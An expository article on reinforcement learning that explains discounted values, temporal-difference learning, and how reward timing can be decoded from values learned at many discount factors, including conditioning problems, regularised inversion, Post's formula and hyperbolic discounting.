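# Reading When an Agent Expects Reward from Values Learned at Many Discount Factors

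## What a discounted value is and what it hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers its designers assign to outcomes. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward (very often zero), and enters a new state. It chooses actions using a rule called a policy, which can be as simple as "always turn left" or as complex as a large neural network, and may involve chance.

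Rewards tend to come late. A chess program might get +1 for winning and nothing for earlier moves, so it needs to estimate future reward as it plays. The standard estimate is a single number for each state, called the state's value, which mixes how much reward lies ahead with how soon it will come. If an agent learns many values for the same state, each weighting near and far rewards differently, then in principle the expected reward at every future time step can be computed from them.

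### Return, discount factor and value

The return is the sum of all rewards from the present onward. In a task that never ends this sum can be infinite, so the usual practice is to discount: multiply a reward's worth by a number γ between 0 and 1, the discount factor, once for every step of delay. A reward r_t that arrives after t steps then counts as γ^t r_t. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trace the formula to a model of utility that Samuelson introduced in 1937. The value of a state s under a given policy is the expected discounted sum:

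V(s) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ^2 r_2 + …] = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

The E stands for an average over the randomness in both the environment and the policy's choices. "Expects" has only this statistical sense, so an agent that expects a reward of 1 in five steps may be certain to get 1 or have an even chance of getting 2 or nothing, and the value is the same. A value depends on the policy as well as the state, since a good position is worth more to an agent that will play it well. Many algorithms store the Q-value, which is the value of taking a particular action first and then following the policy.

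If an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ^2 + … equals 1/(1−γ). This quantity is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards at and beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its size, and one thirty steps away for 4%. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, everything from step H onward can change the value by at most γ^H/(1−γ), which is about 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and H = 50. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound when cutting a prediction off at step H.

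Fedus and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for one more step. Under this interpretation, an agent with γ = 0.9 faces a known, constant 10% risk that the episode ends at each step, so it lasts ten steps on average. Its value is the undiscounted reward it can expect to collect before the episode ends, which equals the value it would have if γ represented impatience instead.

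The choice of γ can decide what the agent does. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two forks in a road. At the first, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch leads to a large reward worth 200γ^4. That is 5.12 at γ = 0.4 and 12.5 at γ = 0.5, so the agent's preference switches from left to right somewhere in between. At the second fork, left again gives 10 at once, while right gives 0, then 50, then −50, which sums to zero. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ^2, which exceeds 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the agent gives the 50 too little weight to choose right, and above it the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

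No single discount factor suits every task either. Samiei and colleagues trained agents at ten discount factors, with effective horizons from 2 to 512 steps, plus an infinite horizon. When the task was to collect 40 rewards scattered around two points on a grid, the best horizon was about 16 steps if the rewards were close together and about 32 if they were spread out. When the task was to reach a distant goal past patches of lava, horizons from 32 to 512 steps did well.

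### Learning a value by temporal differences

An agent seldom knows the probabilities it would need to compute an expectation, so it estimates values from experience. The obvious way is to wait until an episode ends, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and move each state's estimate towards its total. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimates without waiting for the episode to end.

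The agent begins with an estimate V(s) for every state, and these can start anywhere; zero is a common choice. In state s it acts according to its policy, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′. It now has a slightly better basis for judging s than it had a moment ago, namely the reward it just got plus the discounted estimate for the place it has reached, r + γV(s′). This sum is the target. The gap between the target and the old estimate is the prediction error:

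δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where the step size α is between 0 and 1. It repeats this at every time step. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to signal something very like the prediction error δ.

The target contains V(s′), which is itself an estimate, so the agent updates one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a commuter who leaves the office and estimates a 30-minute drive home. Twenty-five minutes later he is still on the highway and expects the rest of the drive to take another 25. A TD learner uses this new estimate to shift the original 30 towards 50 immediately, while a learner that waits for the outcome can't correct it until the commuter gets home.

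In a corridor of four states, A, B, C and D, the agent always walks from A to D, and leaving D gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, the first run changes only D, to 0.5, because the only reward comes on leaving D. On the second run, the step from C to D has the target 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so C rises to 0.225. B starts to change on the third run and A on the fourth, when its estimate becomes 0.046. After many runs, the values of A, B, C and D settle at 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the powers of 0.9 given by the definition.

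The powers of γ come from applying one rule repeatedly. At the end of learning, each value equals the expected reward plus γ times the next value. Replacing the next value by its own reward plus γ times the one after, and continuing in the same way, multiplies the second reward by γ, the third by γ², and so on. No other weighting is consistent with this rule. Let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away. One step later, the same reward is t − 1 steps away and has weight d(t−1). Multiplying the whole next value by a single constant γ is therefore correct only if d(t) = γ d(t−1) for every t, and only γ^t has that property. Fedus and colleagues recount a related result that Strotz proved in 1955, that exponential discounting is the only kind under which a preference between two future rewards never reverses just because time has passed. Hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1+kt), fits human and animal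 choices better but allows such reversals. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains how a weighted sum of exponential discounts can be used in its place.

### Size and delay in one number

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after 5 steps has a value of 0.9^5, or 0.59. A reward of 4.86 after 20 steps is worth 4.86 × 0.9^20, which is also 0.59, as is the value of a reward of 40 after 40 steps or of 0.059 on every step forever. A single value gives only one equation, which isn't enough to determine both the size and the timing of one reward, let alone the whole reward schedule, meaning the list of expected rewards at each future step.

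Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, object that a single number obscures when the agent expects reward and which rewards make up the total. Ruggeri and colleagues make the same objection. They write the Q-value as a sum over future steps of γ^h times the expected reward at step h, but the agent stores only the sum. They want the separate terms because someone inspecting a policy needs to know which rewards the agent is heading for and over what time frame.

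Suppose two agents each have a value of 0.59, the first heading for the reward of 1 and the second for the reward of 4.86, and both will be shut down after ten steps. The first agent still gets its reward, but the second can't reach its own in time and has reason to change course if it can learn about the deadline. Samiei and colleagues describe a similar case, with a small reward nearby and a jackpot far off. If the jackpot remains available, the efficient route picks up the small reward on the way. If the jackpot vanishes after a time limit, the agent has to go there first and come back for the small reward.

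The effect of a delay depends on when it occurs. A pause of five steps before either agent can start multiplies both values by 0.9^5, so they stay equal at 0.35. A door that jams at step 10 delays only the second agent. If every step takes twice as long, the first agent's value drops to 0.35 and the second's to 0.07. An inspector who had the reward schedule could have predicted all of these results, but one who had only the value 0.59 could have predicted only the effect of the initial pause.

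Incomplete learning also makes values ambiguous. After four runs in the corridor, state A had an estimated value of 0.046. If learning had finished, that value would be right for a reward of 1 about 29 steps away, or for a reward of 0.06 three steps away. The reward is actually 1 and three steps away, but the agent hasn't yet had time to learn this. TD estimates start from arbitrary numbers and move gradually towards their targets, so a low value can mean that little reward lies ahead, that a large reward lies far ahead, or that the agent has seldom visited the state. More experience would eventually show whether the last explanation is right, but an outsider who reads the value only once doesn't have that evidence.

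### From one value to a bank of values

In a 1988 paper on TD methods, Sutton credits the earliest well-known use of comparing successive predictions to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of one position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next. Learning at several time scales came later. In *TD Models* (1995), Sutton used TD learning to predict future states as well as rewards, and worked out how to combine models with different degrees of temporal detail in one structure. The aim was to let an agent plan in large jumps where detail didn't matter and in small ones where it did. The paper covers only prediction under fixed behaviour, with two small experiments.

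Nobody learned many predictions in parallel on a large scale until about 2011. According to the abstract of Sutton's talk *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, the advantages of doing so had been clear since the 1990s, but technical problems stood in the way until a new family of TD algorithms appeared in 2008. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) used those algorithms on the Critterbot, a custom-built mobile robot covered in sensors. Horde consists of many small learners called demons. Each demon learns one value, and the designers may choose its policy, its reward and its rule for when to stop counting independently of any overall task.

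One demon learned how long the robot had before it hit an obstacle. The designers gave it a reward of 1 on every step and set γ to 1 until the front proximity sensor passed a threshold, when γ dropped to 0. The value is then the expected number of steps left, each about 30 milliseconds long, and the predictions matched the measured times well. A value can therefore be read directly as a time if the reward is built to count steps. Another demon learned how long the robot's wheel took to stop, and its predictions adapted when the researchers moved the robot from carpet to mid-air to a wood floor. In a further test, eight demons, all with γ = 0.98, learned in parallel to maximise eight different sensor readings while the robot spun about at random. They needed roughly 100,000 steps, compared with about 25,000 for a single demon that practised its own policy. Sutton and colleagues ran the architecture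 with thousands of demons in real time on laptops. The following year, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) noted in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that the main restriction of earlier work, in which a robot had accurately learned thousands of values at once, was that all the values concerned a single policy.

In a bank of values, the state, policy and reward stay fixed and only the discount factor changes from one value to the next, whereas Horde's demons could differ in all of these. Each value learns by the same TD rule with its own γ, so each has its own prediction error at every step. Samiei and colleagues train their ten Q-values this way. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in their discounting, which would give the brain something like such a bank.

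Here are the two rewards that one value couldn't tell apart, as a bank of five would record them.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of 1 after 5 steps | Value of 4.86 after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.000005 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.77 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.95 | 3.98 |

The columns agree only at γ = 0.9. The distant reward's value is close to zero at short horizons and rises steeply as γ approaches 1, while the near reward's value levels off early. The bank of values therefore contains information about timing, and a calculation based on how the values change with γ can separate the two cases. How well that calculation works on imperfect values is a separate question, as is whether the agent uses the timing. The agent that Samiei and colleagues built has all ten Q-values but doesn't calculate from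 them when rewards will arrive. A small network assigns each discount factor a weight that depends on the state, and the agent usually picks the action with the largest weighted sum of Q-values.

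## How reward times are recovered from many discounted values

Finding a reward's delay from a bank of values is easiest when only one reward lies ahead. Suppose it has size R and arrives after t steps. Its value is V_a = Rγ_a^t at one discount factor and V_b = Rγ_b^t at another. Dividing the first by the second cancels R and leaves (γ_a/γ_b)^t, and taking logarithms gives the delay:

t = ln(V_a/V_b) / ln(γ_a/γ_b)

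The size then follows as R = V_a/γ_a^t.

A reward of 1 after 5 steps and a reward of 4.86 after 20 steps both have a value of 0.59 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 their values are 0.951 and 3.975. A reward's delay is the logarithm of the ratio of its two values, divided by ln(0.99/0.9), which is 0.0953. For the near reward, ln(0.951/0.590) is 0.477, so the delay is 5 steps. For the distant one, the logarithm is 1.906, so the delay is 20 steps. Two values at different discount factors are enough to recover both the size and the timing of a single reward.

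*Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (Howard, 2022) gives an intuition for why the comparison works. It models memory, so its exponentials weight the past instead of the future, but the mathematics is the same. When two sums fade at different rates, events much more recent than the shorter time scale count almost fully in both, and events much older than the longer one barely count in either. The difference between the sums therefore depends mostly on events between the two time scales, and sums with many different rates give information about many different intervals.

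### More than one reward ahead

The formula assumes a single reward, so it can give the wrong time when there are several. Suppose rewards of 1 arrive at steps 2 and 10. The value is 1.159 at γ = 0.9 and 1.884 at γ = 0.99, from which the formula gives a single reward of about 1.98 at step 5.1, although no reward arrives near step 5. Detecting the mistake takes a third value, because some single reward fits the first two exactly. At γ = 0.5 the true value is 0.251, nearly all of it from the reward at step 2, whereas a reward of 1.98 at step 5.1 would have a value of 0.058.

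The answer of 5.1 does mean something, though. Write the value as a function of the discount factor, V(γ) = Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the expected reward at step t. Its derivative is Σ tγ^(t−1) r_t. Multiplying by γ and dividing by V gives

d ln V / d ln γ = Σ t γ^t r_t / Σ γ^t r_t

If no reward is negative, the right-hand side is the mean of the arrival times t, weighted by each reward's discounted value, so the slope of ln V against ln γ equals this mean. For the rewards at steps 2 and 10, it is 2.03 steps at γ = 0.5, 4.41 at 0.9 and 5.84 at 0.99, and it approaches 6 as γ approaches 1. The two-discount formula computes the slope between two points, so it gives the average of this mean between γ = 0.9 and 0.99, which is 5.1.

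Differentiating once more gives the variance of the arrival times under the same weights. A variance can't be negative, so the slope never falls as γ rises, and it stays constant only if all the reward arrives after the same delay. Three or more accurate values are enough to test this before trusting the formula.

The formula's result can't be interpreted as a reward time when some rewards are negative. For example, the right branch of Samiei and colleagues' second fork gives a gain and then an equal loss. The formula, applied to that branch's values at γ = 0.9 and 0.99, puts the reward 23 steps in the past.

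An agent can also learn the mean arrival time without comparing discount factors. Let W be the sum Σ tγ^t r_t. Each step along the path shortens every delay by one, so W(s) equals the expectation of γ(V(s′) + W(s′)). A second temporal-difference learner can use this quantity as its target, taking the ordinary value V as an input. In the four-state corridor with γ = 0.9, state A has V = 0.729 and W = 2.187, so W/V gives the correct mean of 3 steps. This method gives the mean at only one discount factor and no information about individual rewards.

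### The bank as a matrix of powers

To recover a whole reward schedule, write the definition of value once for each discount factor in the bank:

V_i = r_0 + γ_i r_1 + γ_i² r_2 + … + γ_i^T r_T

The equations all share the same unknowns, r_0 to r_T, where T is the last step considered. Together they form the matrix equation V = Lr, where V is the list of values, r is the reward schedule, and L is a matrix with one row for each discount factor and one column for each future step. With discount factors 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 and three steps, the rows of L are (1, 0.5, 0.25), (1, 0.9, 0.81) and (1, 0.99, 0.9801). Decoding means recovering r from V.

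Masset and colleagues write the bank this way and point out that it is a z-transform. The z-transform of a sequence r_0, r_1, r_2, … is the function Σ r_t z^(−t), which equals the value when z = 1/γ. The continuous-time counterpart is the Laplace transform, which replaces γ^t with e^(−st), where the decay rate s is −ln γ. Both transforms are invertible, so no two schedules have the same transform.

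As γ shrinks towards 0, every term of V(γ) except r_0 vanishes, so the limit is r_0. Subtracting r_0, dividing by γ and taking the limit again gives r_1, and repeating this gives every expected reward in turn. Exact values over any range of γ, however narrow, also determine the entire schedule of bounded rewards, even if the range isn't close to 0. If two such schedules had the same value at every γ from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, their difference would be a power series in γ that equals zero throughout that range, which is only possible if all its coefficients are zero. The limit procedure is difficult to use in practice because distant rewards barely affect the value when γ is small. At γ = 0.01, a reward of 1 five steps away adds only 0.0000000001.

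A real bank has a finite number of values, and n values can determine at most n unknown rewards. If the bank contains only γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.89 on the next step has exactly the same two values, 1.701 and 1.8711, as a reward of 0.891 now plus a reward of 1 in two steps. The difference between these schedules is the pattern (0.891, −1.89, 1), whose entries are the coefficients of (γ − 0.9)(γ − 0.99). Adding any multiple of this pattern to a schedule, starting at any step, leaves both values unchanged. With n different discount factors and n steps, the values determine a unique schedule. The difference between two schedules with the same values would be a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 that equals zero at n points, so all its coefficients must be zero.

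Fewer values are needed when something is already known about the rewards, such as how many there are. The two-discount formula recovers a reward at any delay from two values because it assumes there is only one reward. With k rewards at unknown steps, there are 2k unknowns, a size and a time for each reward, and 2k exact values determine them. When Masset and colleagues simulated an agent with two upcoming rewards of varying size and timing, a trained network estimated them more accurately from values at five discount factors than at three.

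Cutting the schedule off at step T also introduces an error. If an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, its value at γ = 0.99 is 100, and about 60 of that comes from steps after the fiftieth. A decoder with T = 50 has to assign those 60 units to the first fifty steps. L therefore needs enough columns to cover several effective horizons of the largest discount factor in the bank, which increases the number of unknowns.

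### How small errors grow

Learned values are never exact. If the value at γ = 0.99 is 5% too high, the numerator of the two-discount formula increases by ln(1.05), or about 0.049. This shifts the decoded delay by 0.5 step if the second discount factor is 0.9, but by 4.8 steps if it is 0.98. The shift is larger at 0.98 because the formula divides by the logarithm of the ratio of the two discount factors, which is close to zero when they are nearly equal.

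Choosing discount factors far apart can also make the estimated delay inaccurate. At γ = 0.5, the reward of 4.86 after 20 steps has a value of 0.000005. If the estimate of that value is too high by just 0.01, comparing it with the value at γ = 0.99 gives a delay of 8.8 steps instead of 20. For a fixed error in the value with the lower discount factor, the delay shifts least when that factor is γ_a e^(−1/t). With γ_a = 0.99, this is 0.81 for a delay of 5 steps and 0.94 for a delay of 20, so the best lower factor has an effective horizon of roughly the delay itself. The best pair therefore depends on the delay, which the decoder doesn't know in advance.

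Decoding a full schedule is much more sensitive to errors in the values. Suppose the true schedule is a reward of 1 on the next step and nothing now or in two steps. The bank has exact values at discount factors 0.9 and 0.99, plus a third value that is 0.01 too high. Solving the three equations gives the following schedules.

| Third discount factor | Reward now | Reward after 1 step | Reward after 2 steps |
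|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | −4.46 | 10.45 | −5.00 |

The pattern (0.891, −1.89, 1) is again the cause. Adding it to a schedule leaves the values at 0.9 and 0.99 unchanged and changes the value at 0.95 by only 0.002, so the solution has to include five times the pattern to fit an error of 0.01 there. At γ = 0.5, the pattern changes the value by 0.196, so a small fraction of it is enough to fit the same error.

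This sensitivity is measured by a condition number, which limits how many times larger the relative error in the solution can be than the relative error in the data. A matrix with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned. Grids of successive powers like L are Vandermonde matrices, and *Vandermonde Matrices with Nodes in the Unit Disk and the Large Sieve* (Aubel and Bölcskei, 2017) reviews known results about them. Beckermann proved that the condition number is at least about (1 + √2)^(2n)/(2(n + 1)) for any n positive discount factors and n steps. That is about 2 million for ten steps and 5 × 10^13 for twenty. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so at twenty steps rounding alone can destroy all but two or three digits of the answer.

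Adding more values averages out some random error, but the benefit is limited because the rows of L remain smooth, similar curves. Even if evenly spaced discount factors filled the whole interval from 0 to 1, the condition number for ten steps would be about 4 million.

The difficulty comes from restricting γ to positive real numbers. *How Bad Are Vandermonde Matrices?* (2015) finds that nearly all large Vandermonde matrices are badly ill-conditioned. The few exceptions include matrices built from complex numbers equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, which correspond to the Fourier transform and have a condition number of 1, the best possible. *A large deviation perspective on ratio observables in reset processes* (2019) describes two ways to invert a z-transform numerically. The first cuts the series off after N terms and solves for them from the function's values at N or more points,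 as a decoder does with a bank. The second evaluates the function around the circle and applies an inverse Fourier transform. The second method needs the function's values at complex numbers, but a bank of ordinary learned values gives them only at points between 0 and 1.

The errors that grow in this way are those that differ from one value to the next, such as a neural network's approximation errors or the noise in recordings from separate neurons. Errors due to chance in the agent's experience need not grow. Suppose all the values start at zero and learn by temporal differences from the same experience, with the same step size. Each estimate is then always a sum of powers of γ whose coefficients don't depend on γ, and inverting the bank returns those coefficients. An unlucky run of rewards therefore changes the recovered schedule by about as much as it changed the agent's experience.

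### Inverting with a constraint

Since an unconstrained solution can contain rewards of 10 and −5 that nobody should believe, practical decoders look for a modest schedule that fits the values approximately. Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020), in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, choose the schedule r that minimises

‖Lr − V‖² + α²‖r‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first term penalises a poor fit to the values, and the second penalises large rewards, with the constant α setting the weight of the second. This method is called Tikhonov regularisation, and the minimum has an explicit formula.

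The formula uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix into separate pieces. Each piece pairs a pattern over future time, v_i, with a pattern over discount factors, u_i, and has a strength σ_i, its singular value. A schedule shaped like v_i produces a bank of values shaped like u_i, scaled by σ_i. To invert the matrix without regularisation, measure how much of each u_i the bank contains, divide by σ_i, and add up that much of each v_i. Regularisation multiplies each contribution by one extra factor:

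r = Σ [σ_i²/(σ_i² + α²)] × [(u_i · V)/σ_i] × v_i

The extra factor is close to 1 for pieces much stronger than α and close to 0 for pieces much weaker. With this factor and the division by σ_i combined, no piece magnifies an error by more than 1/(2α).

With discount factors 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 and three steps, the strengths are 2.85, 0.09 and 0.0007. The weakest piece has the time pattern (0.38, −0.82, 0.43), which is almost the same up-down-up shape that ruined the solution in the table, and dividing by 0.0007 magnifies any trace of it about 1,400 times. Setting α = 0.01 multiplies this piece by 0.005 and leaves the other two nearly intact. An error of 0.01 in the middle value then changes each decoded reward by at most about 0.05. However, the reward of 1 on the next step is decoded as roughly 0.31 now, 0.34 after one step and 0.35 after two. The decoder recovers the total correctly but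 loses the timing almost completely, because it had to suppress the only piece that could have located the reward within these three steps.

Choosing α is a matter of judgement. Masset and colleagues, who applied the method to dopamine neurons, set α where the singular values pass from large to negligible. They found that damping the components gradually with α was more robust than keeping a fixed number of them and discarding the rest. Tano and colleagues report that decoding generally worked better when the discount factors were evenly spaced in 1/ln γ, which spaces the effective horizons evenly.

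To isolate the effect of regularisation, Tano and colleagues simulated an agent that received rewards of 1 only at steps 1 and 8, with no noise in its learned values. Inversion without regularisation (α = 0) recovered the schedule perfectly. With α = 0.0001, both rewards came out lower and wider, and the later one was distorted more. They explain that regularisation damps the components of the singular value decomposition with small singular values, which describe the far future, while those with large singular values mostly describe the near future.

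The blur comes from the discounted values themselves, whichever method decodes them. Moving a reward of 1 from step 5 to step 6 changes its discounted value by γ^5 − γ^6, which is greatest at γ = 5/6, where it equals 0.067. Moving the reward from step 50 to step 51 changes no value by more than about 0.007, so an error of 0.01 in each value hides the difference whatever discount factors the bank contains. Moving it from step 50 to step 60 gives the same maximum change as moving it from step 5 to step 6, because γ^50 − γ^60 is γ^5 − γ^6 with γ^10 in place of γ. For errors of a given size, the smallest shift in timing that a decoder can detect is therefore a fixed proportion of the delay, so a decoder that can only just separate step 5 from step 6 can only just separate step 50 from step 60.

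### Post's formula

A much older method, which Post published in 1930, makes the proportional blur explicit. It works in continuous time, where the value is F(s) = ∫ e^(−sτ) f(τ) dτ and f(τ) is the rate of expected reward at a delay τ. *Predicting the future with a scale-invariant temporal memory for the past* (2021) gives the formula with its constants:

f̃(τ*) = ((−1)^k / k!) × s^(k+1) × (d^k F/ds^k), evaluated at s = k/τ*

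The reward at delay τ* can be estimated from the k-th derivative of the value with respect to the decay rate, evaluated at the decay rate k/τ*, where k is a chosen whole number. Post proved that the estimate converges on the true reward schedule as k grows, a result that *Cognitive computation using neural representations of time and space* (2020) describes.

Differentiating e^(−sτ) k times multiplies it by (−τ)^k. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the true schedule, with weights proportional to τ^k e^(−sτ), which peak at τ*. This weighting window has a standard deviation of τ*√(k+1)/k. With k = 38, that is 16% of the delay, or about 0.8 steps for a reward 5 steps away and 3.3 steps for one 20 steps away. With k = 4, it is 56% of the delay. In Howard's version, a single reward produces one smooth bump that peaks slightly early, at k/(k+1) times the true delay.

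A larger k makes the window narrower, but it also requires a higher derivative, and derivatives amplify noise. A program with only a list of values has to estimate the fourth derivative from differences between five neighbouring values, with weights 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1, and then divide by the fourth power of the spacing. If the spacing is 0.1, the division multiplies the errors by 10,000. Howard acknowledges that sensitivity to noise grows with k and that this is a real problem, since high values of k seem necessary to match neural data. Tano and colleagues found the method very sensitive to noise and used the regularised inversion for all their results. They also trained a decoder starting from a smoothed version of Post's weights, which gave reasonable schedules but was less reliable and required more computation. Masset and colleagues object that the method isn't robust unless the bank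 samples the discount factors densely.

Post's formula still has advantages. Its weights are fixed in advance, so it needs no training or matrix inversion, and each estimate depends only on values with similar discount factors, so neurons could plausibly compute it. Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*, use it to build a compressed memory of the past, which they link to present events to predict what will follow and when. Their example is a cup of very hot coffee, which burns the mouth now but will be delicious in a few minutes. They note that the exponentially fading sums already contain the same information as the timeline, and that inverting them lets the agent use this information in units of time without further decoding.

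### One policy for every value

All of these calculations assume that the bank's values share one reward schedule. They do if every value belongs to the same policy. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the agent moves from each state to each other state under that policy, and let r now stand for the list of expected immediate rewards in each state. The values then satisfy V = r + γPV. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that for a fixed policy this equation is linear and has a direct solution, V = (I − γP)^(−1) r, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The solution expands into a series:

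V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + γ³P³r + …

The term P^t r is the expected reward t steps from each starting state. Neither P nor r depends on γ, so changing the discount factor changes only the weights in the series. For a task that is sure to end, *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) can therefore use the policy's transition probabilities to write the undiscounted value as the discounted value plus a series of corrections.

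Agents that learn to act usually learn optimal values rather than the values of a fixed policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both the fixed-policy equation and the one for optimal values, Q* = r + γPV*, where V* is the value of the best action in each state. The best action can depend on the discount factor, and then the transition probabilities under the best policy do too.

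In the first of Samiei and colleagues' forks, left gives 10 at once and right is worth 200γ^4. An agent that learns the best achievable value at each discount factor will record 10 at γ = 0.4, from going left, and 12.5 at γ = 0.5, from going right. The two-discount formula turns these numbers into a reward of 25 exactly one step away, which neither branch has. Going right is best at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so for that pair the formula correctly gives 200 after four steps. The values alone aren't enough to identify the pairs for which the formula works.

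Learning Q-values for a single policy at many discount factors takes care. In one of their simulations, Masset and colleagues trained a network to land a spacecraft, with Q-values at 25 discount factors besides the one that controlled the craft. They write that all of these Q-values learned the consequences of the controlling policy, because every update concerned the action that policy had taken. But a Q-value also depends on the next action its target assumes. If each discount factor's target uses the best next action according to its own Q-values, as in ordinary Q-learning, the Q-values move towards those of up to 25 different policies. For all the Q-values to describe the controlling policy, every target has to use the next action that policy would choose.

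A policy that is still changing causes a milder form of the problem, because each value mixes rewards that followed older and newer behaviour. Tiganj and colleagues avoid this by studying prediction alone. They acknowledge that an agent that also chooses its actions would have to learn its policy and its estimate of the future together, because each depends on the other.

### What expected rewards leave out

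Even with exact values at every discount factor, all for the same policy, inverting the bank gives only E[r_t], the average reward at each future step. The bank can't distinguish a certain reward of 0.5 from a coin toss between 1 and nothing at the same step, because the two cases have the same value at every γ.

The schedule also omits how rewards at different times depend on each other. Suppose the expected reward is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.5 at step 10. There could be a single reward of 1 that is equally likely to come at either step. Alternatively, a separate coin toss at each step could decide whether a reward of 1 arrives, or a single toss could decide whether both rewards arrive or neither does. An agent that needs a total of at least 1 to survive is safe in the first case, has a 25% chance of dying in the second and a 50% chance in the third, but the bank of values is identical in all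 three. For the same reason, a wide bump in a decoded schedule could mean several small rewards in a row or one reward whose timing is uncertain, even if the decoder adds no blur.

Separating these cases requires more values rather than a better inversion method. Tano and colleagues add values that count a reward only if it exceeds a given threshold, which yields the probability of each reward size at each step. They need another set of values to handle sums of several rewards. The average also covers every path the environment might take, as Tiganj and colleagues point out for their own timeline. To predict what follows a particular sequence of its own actions, an agent still needs a model of the environment that can simulate that sequence.

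## Hyperbolic agents built from many exponential discounts

Researchers have built several agents that learn values at many discount factors, usually to implement hyperbolic discounting rather than to learn when rewards arrive. Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1+kt), where the constant k sets how fast the weight falls with delay. These agents matter here because the designer's choice of how the agent uses its values determines whether any timing information in them can affect behaviour.

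### Preference reversal and the uncertain hazard

Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366. An exponential discounter can't make both choices, because the extra day multiplies the larger sum by γ in each case, so the comparison is always between 1 and 1.1γ. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day makes both. It values $1.1 million tomorrow at about $917,000, which is less than $1 million now, but it values $1 million in 365 days at about $13,500 and $1.1 million in 366 days at about $14,800.

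Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, argued that such preferences need not be a mistake. A delayed reward is worth less if something might prevent it, such as the death of whoever is waiting for it. The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If λ is known and constant, the reward survives a delay t with probability e^(−λt), so its expected value is discounted exponentially with γ = e^(−λ).

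Suppose instead that the recipient doesn't know λ and thinks small values likelier than large ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), whose mean is k. The chance of survival is then an average over all the possible hazard rates:

s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

The integral runs from 0 to infinity. The curve flattens because long survival is evidence that the world is safe. After the agent survives for a time t, its expected hazard rate is k/(1+kt). With k = 0.05, the rate starts at 5% per step, drops to 2.5% after 20 steps and reaches 0.5% after 180. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) works out how the agent's belief about the hazard rate changes with experience, for a wider family of beliefs that includes this one.

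*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) separates two things that people call preference reversal, and Sozou's model explains only the first. The first is choosing differently in two problems that differ only in how far off the rewards are. The second is changing one's mind about a single pair of rewards as the rewards come closer, as when someone plans in February to do a tax return on April 1 and then puts it off to April 15.

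Sozou's model doesn't produce the second kind. Suppose the person with k = 0.2 picks the $1.1 million a year ahead and the offer is still open on day 365. Having survived that long, they should now use k = 0.2/74, or 0.0027. Tomorrow's $1.1 million is then worth about $1,097,000, so they still prefer to wait. The ratio between the two values is the same as it was a year earlier, whatever the initial belief about λ, because surviving to day 365 raises both probabilities by the same factor. Only an agent that goes back to the original k each day will change its mind. The person does discount the future less as time goes on, but this doesn't reverse their preference in either direction, contrary to Dasgupta and Maskin's claim that it leads to the opposite reversal.

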